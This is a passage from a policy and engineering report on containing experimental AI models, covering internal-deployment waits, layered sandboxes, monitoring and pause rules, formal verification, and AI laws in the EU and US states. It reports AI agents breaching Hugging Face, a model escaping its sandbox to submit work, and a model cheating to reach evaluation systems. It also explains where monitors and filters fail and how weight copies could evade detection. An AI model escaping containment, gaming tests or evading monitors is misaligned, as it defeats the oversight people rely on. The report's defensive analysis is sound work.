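The assessment was still worth doing, because a model that tried to steal its weights might have shown it within a day. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the new step important and overlooked. A later Anthropic system card reports that monitoring of internal use again caught rare misbehaviour, this time by Mythos 5.1. Developers should therefore expect to keep learning about a model's behaviour after the first approval.

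### OpenAI's return to work after July

OpenAI paused research runs over the Hugging Face breach, then restored access in stages. It brought back a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload (a training run, evaluation or experiment) to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

Company policy also required a pause for Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that it had never before paused development over safety. In August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because that work could inform decisions about the rest.

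Resuming required monitoring as well as isolation. OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

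This practice is the closest of the three to the rule of one power for one purpose. Because workloads were approved separately, a low-risk experiment did not have to wait for a high-risk one and could not be used to justify the high-risk one. But OpenAI has not published how many requests it refused or who had the final say on each, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews were. The misconfiguration that gave a model web access on September 20 also shows that reviewing the intended setup is not enough unless someone keeps checking the actual one.

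### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic describes this as an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

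Amodei wants the law to go further. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Amodei argues that AI companies have long used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these two uses.

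Forecasters have estimated how much time such waits would buy.

| Wait | Estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland: full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
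| 60 days | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They are medians or single results from very uncertain forecasts, and both papers use models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland's figures also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

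Häggström makes a cruder estimate. If six more generations of Claude would put AI beyond Anthropic's control, and no progress happened during the 14-day waits, the waits would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate when Anthropic could stop building such systems altogether. In the essay Häggström was criticising, Amodei had already rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

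A more basic weakness of the wait, as a form of extension review, is that it ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned. Two weeks of rigorous testing could reveal a good reason to withhold the model from research, but the commitment does not require the tests or state what result would extend the delay. It also does not restrict other internal uses, so a model barred from capabilities research could spend those two weeks editing the company's other software.

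### Deadlines and reviewers

Short deadlines limit some kinds of test much more than others. With enough computers, a team can run 3,000 one-hour tests in an afternoon, but seeing what a model does on the third day of a continuous task takes more than two days, however many computers the team has. OpenAI's long-running model forgot instructions as its runs got longer, and a one-day test could easily miss that kind of failure.

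This is one reason *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. More capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents. Under the proposal, the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the period ends, people inside the company may use that version only for safety testing. The hash prevents the developer from testing one version and using another. The developer can keep training the model during the wait, because a rule against this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

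This combines the strengths of Anthropic's two practices, since it requires testing before internal use and allows more than a day for that testing. Its weakness is again that a calendar period can end before anyone has good evidence. A better rule would treat the period as a minimum and also require a safety case that an independent reviewer accepts.

None of the three practices left the final decision to an independent party. Anthropic's employees ran the 24-hour assessment and its research leaders reviewed the result. They know the model better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wanted to use it. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra, which improves the evidence but leaves the decision with OpenAI.

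Amodei has conceded part of this criticism. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his remark about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see failed test runs that a report might leave out, but unless they can also block decisions, they are better able to report problems than to prevent them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

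### Allowing only released models in AI research

Most early safety policies focused on testing before public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach is borrowed from products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. A model can also cause harm inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public could read about its incidents.

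Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes addressing this problem with a simple rule that AI companies may use only publicly released models in their internal research. Outsiders could then see how capable the models behind AI progress were. Brinton estimates that from late February to late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees scored an average of about 5 points higher on a capability index than the company's public models. He thinks the rule would preserve companies' revenue and the US lead over China, but accepts that it would not slow development enough by itself.

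The rule is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, which is an advantage over a safety case that runs to hundreds of pages. However, it gives developers a new reason to release a dangerous model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to either give up using the model in research or offer it to everyone, including criminals. Brinton might answer that the rule is meant to make developers give up such models, but a company in a close race would feel pressure to release them instead.

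Public release is also poor evidence that a model is safe for research. A model could be safe for public users behind a chat window and a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but unsafe as a research agent that can edit training code. Conversely, a model that strangers could misuse to attack hospitals might do little harm if only ten vetted researchers used it to test defences. Safety researchers often need to study the strongest model before its release, so a workable rule would have to exempt them, and someone would have to decide which research counts as safety research.

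A cap on computing power avoids some of these problems. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, compares capping the share of computing power that a company spends on capabilities research with restricting which models may do AI research. It finds the cap similarly good or slightly better, and recommends both if politically feasible, because the cap would slow progress immediately while the restrictions on models would have more effect in the long run. A cap gives companies no reason to rush a release, but it would still let an untested model work on its successor with less computing power. Developers would therefore need an extension review to decide whether that model should be doing the work at all.

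## Engineering that makes a boundary hold

A restriction on what a system may do has no effect until something enforces it on each action the system attempts. Engineers usually use several layers of enforcement because any one may contain a mistake.

### One request and seven layers

Suppose a company asks an experimental agent to find out why its billing program keeps crashing. The agent suspects that unusual addresses cause the crashes. It writes a script that opens a file of customer records and connects to a public database to check the addresses. The plan isn't malicious, but the script would send customers' addresses outside the company.

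When the script tries to open the file of customer records, a permission check first looks up what the agent's account can access. The account covers crash logs and billing code but not customer records, so the check refuses the request. This works only if every request goes through the check and the check identifies the requester correctly. If an engineer with access to customer records started the agent under her own account, the check will apply her permissions and let the script open the file.

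A restricted tool limits what the agent can request. The agent gets a tool that takes a crash number and returns that crash's log with the names removed, instead of a general command for opening files. But the agent also writes scripts, which can try to open files without the tool, so the tool achieves little unless a sandbox limits the scripts too. Similarly, Wei and colleagues point out that a well-defined interface for agent plugins helps developers check that the parts fit together but does not establish that they are isolated.

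In the sandbox, the operating system blocks the script from opening files outside the agent's folder or connecting to the network. A typical sandbox shares the operating system's core, the kernel, with everything else on the computer, so it depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw. It also depends on careful setup, since the person who set it up may have copied the customer file into the agent's folder for convenience.

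A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. If the agent runs in a separate one, a script that escaped the sandbox would still be on a machine that holds only the agent's work. This protects the customer records if nobody has left a copy of them or a password to them on that machine, and if the software that isolates virtual machines has no exploitable flaw.

Suppose somebody did leave a copy there, and the script opens it and tries to connect to the address database. Network rules, which run outside the virtual machine, discard any traffic not going to an approved destination. They work the same way whatever the script is for, but they don't help if an approved destination forwards the traffic, or if the machine is on a different network from the one the rules cover.

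A monitor examines the record of these events. A refused file and a refused connection could each be a mistake, but together they look like an attempt to send data out. The monitor needs a complete record, so engineers should keep the record where the agent cannot edit it, as Ganesan did with the Infinity Machine's protected kernel. An alert that takes 20 minutes is nearly useless if the data left in the first second, so the earlier layers, such as the network rules, must still be blocking the script when the alert arrives.

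Finally, a person can pause the run. This works only if the alert arrives, the person has the authority to stop the work, and the stop command functions. The other layers must also have limited the damage enough that stopping still helps.

### Default denial, least privilege and expiry

The permission check in this example refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed, a rule known as default denial. Suppose the server holds 10,000 files and the agent needs 40. An engineer who lists the forbidden files has to consider the other 9,960 and every file added later. If she forgets one, nobody notices until the agent opens it. If she lists the 40 allowed files instead, forgetting one makes the task fail, and somebody complains.

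Under the principle of least privilege, the list gives the agent read-only access to those 40 files and no power to grant further permissions. OpenAI applies the principle to its research workloads by attaching permissions to roles. The principle is harder to follow for agents than for conventional programs, because nobody knows in advance exactly which files an open-ended task will require. Starting with a short list and letting the agent ask for more is safer than granting broad access to avoid interruptions, but someone has to review the requests.

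Expiring permissions limit how long a mistake matters. If an agent needs a permission for two hours on three days a month, that is 6 of about 720 hours, so a permission limited to those hours would be useless to a thief more than 99% of the time. However, many operating systems check permission only when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can keep reading after the permission expires. Shutting down the program's virtual machine at the same moment prevents this. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of expiry, since the permission would last until somebody remembered to cancel it.

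### Why layers fail together

If three layers each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01³ of cases, or one in a million. But one cause can sometimes defeat all three. Let q be the chance that a given layer fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that defeats every layer. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is

P = c + (1 − c) × iⁿ,

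where c = βq is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and i = (q − c)/(1 − c) is the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons when it does not. Nuclear engineers use a similar calculation, the beta-factor model, for backup equipment.

If each layer's failure rate q is 1% and a tenth of failures share a cause, the shared failure rate c is 0.1% and the independent failure rate i is about 0.9%. All three layers then fail together in about one case in a thousand, which is a thousand times the rate given by multiplying the three layers' failure rates together.

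| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures share a cause, a third layer adds little and a fourth adds almost nothing. A developer should then look for the shared causes before adding another layer. The percentages are illustrative, and a real developer would have few incidents to estimate β from.

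One shared cause in the incidents of 2026 was the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four break-ins. It removed the network boundary and also made it false to tell the models that they were in a simulation. The models' own restraint was therefore weakest in the same runs that had no network boundary.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that a configuration mistake made one of its hacking tasks impossible to solve, and that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to access the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and the attempt did no damage. The alert was useful because it did not depend on the test being set up correctly.

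A shared service can also cause several boundaries to fail together. Flaws in the package service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared undermined both the boundary between agents and the boundary between agents and the internet. Adding more sandboxes of the same kind would not have helped.

The third cause is a false belief that a system is offline. Before the July breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, partly because they could combine capable models with network access. Its monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the breach. If a team leaves a run unmonitored because it believes the run has no network connection, and that belief is wrong, the run has neither isolation nor monitoring. The team can easily test the belief by running a small program in each sandbox that tries to contact an outside address every few minutes, and raising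 an alarm if it succeeds.

### Turchin's nuclear model

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) proposes an early layered design for AI containment, modelled on nuclear power stations. It collects more than 50 ideas into four levels.

| Level | In a nuclear power station | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reactor whose physics limits a runaway reaction | A design that fails safely, for example by halting |
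| 2 | Detectors that trigger an emergency shutdown | Limits on self-improvement, and circuit breakers |
| 3 | A containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Measures to stop an AI that has escaped |

A circuit breaker here automatically shuts the system down when a specified trigger occurs, such as an attempt to read the system's own source code, an unexplained rise in memory use, or an attempt to use a decoy that looks like an easy way to gain power.

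Turchin puts isolation only third because he thinks a developer who needs it has probably failed already. He guesses isolation might have a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The design depends more on catching what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when a system that has been cooperating starts to work against its owners. A system cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision should be visible for a short time. This argument works only if an observer can read the system's thoughts, and Turchin acknowledges that the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque.

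If four levels each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. Turchin also calculates that 30 weak measures, each failing 90% of the time, would all fail together about 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰). Shared causes can raise that figure sharply. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that defeats every measure, the formula above gives about a 12% chance that all 30 fail.

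Turchin himself doubts that the chances of failure at each stage can be multiplied. An agent capable enough to get through one stage may be capable enough to get through them all, or may find a route that avoids them. A reactor doesn't pose this problem because a chain reaction does not look for weaknesses. He therefore recommends the design for systems of roughly human ability, not for superintelligence. He also expects any containment to fail if people use it for long enough, so he recommends rationing use. If each use of a powerful system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of passing without one.

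The full design would also cost billions of dollars and might be obsolete by the time anyone finished it. Turchin adds that a good containment system could encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments. Developers who remove a model's refusals because they trust the sandbox face this risk.

### OpenAI's monitoring and pause rule

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring resembles Turchin's second level. It covers all tool use by Astra, and tool use by Sol-level models during reinforcement learning and evaluations.

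Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. The investigators check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated stages before any human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

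The stages exist because nobody could read everything that a detector flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors raise 100,000 false alarms a day and each of the three later stages dismisses 90% of those it receives, leaving 100 for people to examine. But each stage can also miss a real problem. If each of the four stages passes on 95% of the real problems that reach it, only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% get through to a person. Adding a filter therefore makes it more likely that a real alarm gets lost, unlike adding a barrier, which makes an escape less likely.

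OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and gives its safety, security and research teams another 30 minutes to rule out a critical alert or pause the activity. This rule is strong because staff who are still unsure when that time runs out have to pause, so the people who want to continue must provide the evidence.

The rule still relies on people to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert, but OpenAI says the teams are expected to pause it. In its report on the July breach, OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

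Together, the two periods can last an hour. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would write 180,000 tokens in that time, so the barriers have to hold while people decide. OpenAI's *Control Room*, an announcement from November 2026, describes a newer central system that shortens the last step by halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. At the same speed, the model would write up to 1,750 tokens before it halted. Halting the output does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started on another machine.

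Control Room is designed to stop the models' output if it goes down, so an agent that managed to disable it should only stop itself. Turchin suggested something similar in 2021, a system that turns the AI off unless people confirm every hour that it should continue. With this design, a fault in the safety system interrupts research, but that also gives the company a strong reason to keep the system working.

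The Next Web reports that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, that OpenAI will not charge customers for this, and that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computation it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came days after the breach. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well they would detect new kinds.

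The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. OpenAI's token-level detectors are useful partly because they inspect internal activity and don't need the model to write down its reasoning. But they must recognise a pattern of activity as suspicious, which may be harder for kinds of misbehaviour their designers have never seen.

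Monitoring a system also does not guarantee the ability to stop it. In a guide for outside developers, OpenAI says it can automatically block some monitored conversations but can only send an alert for others, because those requests do not use any of the mechanisms that identify a continuing conversation. A third type of request is not covered by this monitoring. Developers of experimental systems need to make a similar list for their own runs, recording separately what they monitor and what they can stop.

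### What a proof can establish about a sandbox

Formal verification aims to prove that a sandbox will withstand every attack of a given kind, whereas testing can show only that it withstood certain attacks. Engineers write a precise specification of what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for all possible inputs. In 2009, researchers completed such a proof for the best-known example, seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Later proofs showed that seL4 also enforces access controls between programs.

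Such a proof is especially attractive for containing AI because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Developers have to repeat a security test when a more capable model arrives, since the new model may try something the old one could not. A proof about the kernel does not depend on who wrote the program running on it, so it remains valid for the new model as long as its assumptions are true and nobody changes the kernel's code.

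Most of the remaining risk lies in the assumptions. The original seL4 proof depended on the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code being correct, but in 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in most modern processors that weakened the isolation between programs. Size also makes verification difficult. Linux, which many sandboxes rely on, has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one computer runs only some of them. Better automated provers may reduce the work, but for now it makes more sense to verify a small component that everything else depends on.

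Network rules are good candidates for exhaustive checking because they are finite and fairly simple. For example, engineers can check a version of OpenAI's rule that a single compromise must not open a route to the internet. They list every component and permitted connection, assume an attacker controls one component, and calculate what a sandbox could then contact. Repeating this for each component in a network of 200 takes 200 checks, or 19,900 if engineers also want to cover every pair of compromised components.

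This check can find problems that a simpler one misses. If a sandbox may contact a software store, and the store may contact the internet, a check of direct routes will pass the sandbox because it has no direct route out. When engineers treat the store as compromised, the fuller check finds the route through it. But the proof depends on a complete list of connections. If someone adds one without recording it, the proof will be wrong about the real network, even though it is still valid for the recorded one.

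Turchin objects that developers who prove a system safe must also prove that the proof is correct, and this could continue forever. The problem is less serious than it sounds for software, because a small program can check a very long proof, and many people can inspect that program. He is still right that a system with a safety proof could be unsafe, but for a different reason. Somebody has to write the specification, and a computer cannot confirm that it includes everything people care about. For example, a proof that no network traffic leaves a sandbox does not cover an employee who copies the agent's code out and runs it elsewhere.

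Verifying a sandbox does not ensure that anyone uses it. A researcher in a hurry may start a run with an old configuration file, or on a machine that the verification did not cover. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing the model's weights only to machines whose configuration matches the approved one. A run with the wrong settings would then fail to start, alerting the researcher before the model did anything.

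## Limits set by law, agreement and published codes

Engineers can stop a model from crossing a boundary, but their company can still remove that boundary. Preventing this takes a law, an agreement with others, or at least a public promise that outsiders can hold the company to. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their precautions and report some accidents. None of them prohibits developers from connecting an experimental system to the internet, letting it modify itself or leaving it running.

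### The EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) mainly regulates products. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The stated aim, in a passage reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, is to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

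The Act is stricter about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list the extra duties, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that these duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk. Extra affordances can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules, but those rules do not prohibit any particular affordance.

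Lawyers have not settled whether these duties cover a model that its developer never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out both sides. The Act covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. A company whose Dublin staff use an unreleased agent may therefore have put it into service. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties.

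However, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing general-purpose models on the market, not putting them into service. Apollo Research replies that companies' internal models usually run inside systems with tools and permissions, and that a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. This reply is reasonable for a coding agent that hundreds of employees use, but much weaker for a model that exists only in a training run, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly did.

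If a company later sells a model in the EU, its duties also cover the model's development. Pistillo notes that signatories to the EU's voluntary code agree to continue developing such a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU comes to limiting training, but developers judge the risks themselves. Even this commitment may not cover a model that the company never sells.

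### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 explicitly cover internal use of AI models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its precautions before using a model extensively internally.

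The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
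| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
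| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that does not follow its own framework can face these penalties, so a published design boundary can become legally enforceable. But the laws do not specify which boundaries a framework must contain. A specific promise, such as training models without live internet access, creates a clear legal risk for the company, while a vague promise of "appropriate isolation" creates very little. A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

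New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so it is closer to a business registration than a safety licence. New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

#### Which escapes a developer must report

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

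- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

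The Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth definition might cover it, but exploiting a flaw in a package service does not clearly deceive a developer, and it is debatable whether the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a similar breach under any of the three laws.

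The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators deliberately narrowed the definition by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Narrowing the definition was practical, since an agency that received a report of every blocked network request would soon stop reading the reports. But an escape that harms nobody still gives a warning, and a better rule would cover any case in which a system gained access that its boundary was supposed to deny.

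The deadlines also depend on when a breach counts as discovered. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it through the security alert of July 19, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22 and a 15-day deadline on August 3. But a team at the company had noticed some of the activity in late May. If that counted as discovery, both deadlines would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face.

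All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries each year. Confidentiality keeps attackers from learning about a flaw, but other developers may also not learn about it in time to fix their own sandboxes.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as the law's most significant difference from those of California and New York. Those two states require developers only to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment.

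The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require that the documents stay on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

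The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. If a developer commits in its framework to sandboxes that block outgoing traffic by default, an auditor can inspect them. A developer whose framework doesn't mention sandboxes could pass the audit without having any.

### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They issued a statement proposing five red lines for AI: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about the other four. Under the first, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and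 help. This covers self-modification and one form of persistence, two of the powers in this report.

The signatories were individual scientists, so the statement did not bind any government or company. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. None of the four laws bans replication or self-improvement. Both appear in official documents as things to measure instead. For example, the EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

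Companies are openly pursuing that ability. Pistillo quotes one leading developer's goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". This need not cross the red line, because people would approve the work. But the statement does not define approval. The people who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine approved the experiment, but not each change that its agents made to their own code. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research has a similar purpose to the red line, but it delays this use rather than forbidding it.

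The wording about replication is stricter because it covers what a system is *able* to do. Some models with public weights have already completed the whole replication process in simplified tests, so on a literal reading they may have exceeded the limit even if they have never tried to spread.

#### Detecting a violation

A developer can test whether a model is able to replicate itself, as the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have done. An actual attempt is easiest to detect when the weight files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which leaves time to detect the transfer. A compressed model with 30 billion weights might take up 15 gigabytes and could be copied over the same connection in 20 minutes. If its weights were already public, the agent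 could download them to another machine, and there would be no outgoing transfer to detect.

Unauthorised self-improvement is harder to detect from network traffic, because it can happen entirely inside a data centre. The developer could compare every training job and every change to an agent's scaffold with a record of who approved it. An outside inspector would need those records too, and a way to confirm that they covered all the company's computers. Without that access, one country could not tell whether a laboratory in another was keeping to the agreement.

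### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to California's law and the EU's code. The security measures it lists include a useful design boundary, which is to run models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic. It also sets three tiers of risk for loss of control. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, and one in the third can acquire resources against active countermeasures. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks from self-improvement, and does not specify which powers a model loses when it reaches a higher tier.

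OpenAI's governance framework covers models that the company has released and, "in some cases", internal models for risks from circumventing oversight. California's law is broader, because it treats circumvention as only one example of the risks from internal use. Another such risk is that an employee could use an unreleased model to design a pathogen. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may cover some of these other cases. OpenAI assesses the governance framework at least once a year and says that it "may" seek outside advice.

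OpenAI's strictest limits are offline training and a rule that no single compromise may open a route to the internet. Both appear in its announcements of August and October 2026, but neither is in its governance framework. California could penalise OpenAI for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it would be harder to penalise the company for dropping a precaution that is not in the framework.

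NVIDIA's framework lists restrictions on a system's autonomy and tools among its safety measures. Such restrictions are closer to a design boundary than a promise to train a model well would be, because engineers can check which tools a system has. But a list of available measures is much weaker than a rule stating which systems must lose which tools, and when.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. By contrast, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox to submit its work.

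The draft targets a common cause of the escapes of 2026, but it describes how a model should behave and does not block any action. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, there is no evidence of how well a model can learn these rules, or whether it would still follow them after testers removed its other safeguards.

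### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

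| | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each point. A company could score three times the median using only these existing commitments.

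The lowest marks in risk treatment were for assurance, meaning measures against a model that might escape its developer's control. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI had listed properties that its safeguards should ensure, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurable test of whether they did. Companies scored higher on protecting their model weights from theft (Amazon got 74%), probably because computer security is a much older field. The low assurance scores are worrying for experimental systems, whose developers also need protection from the model itself.

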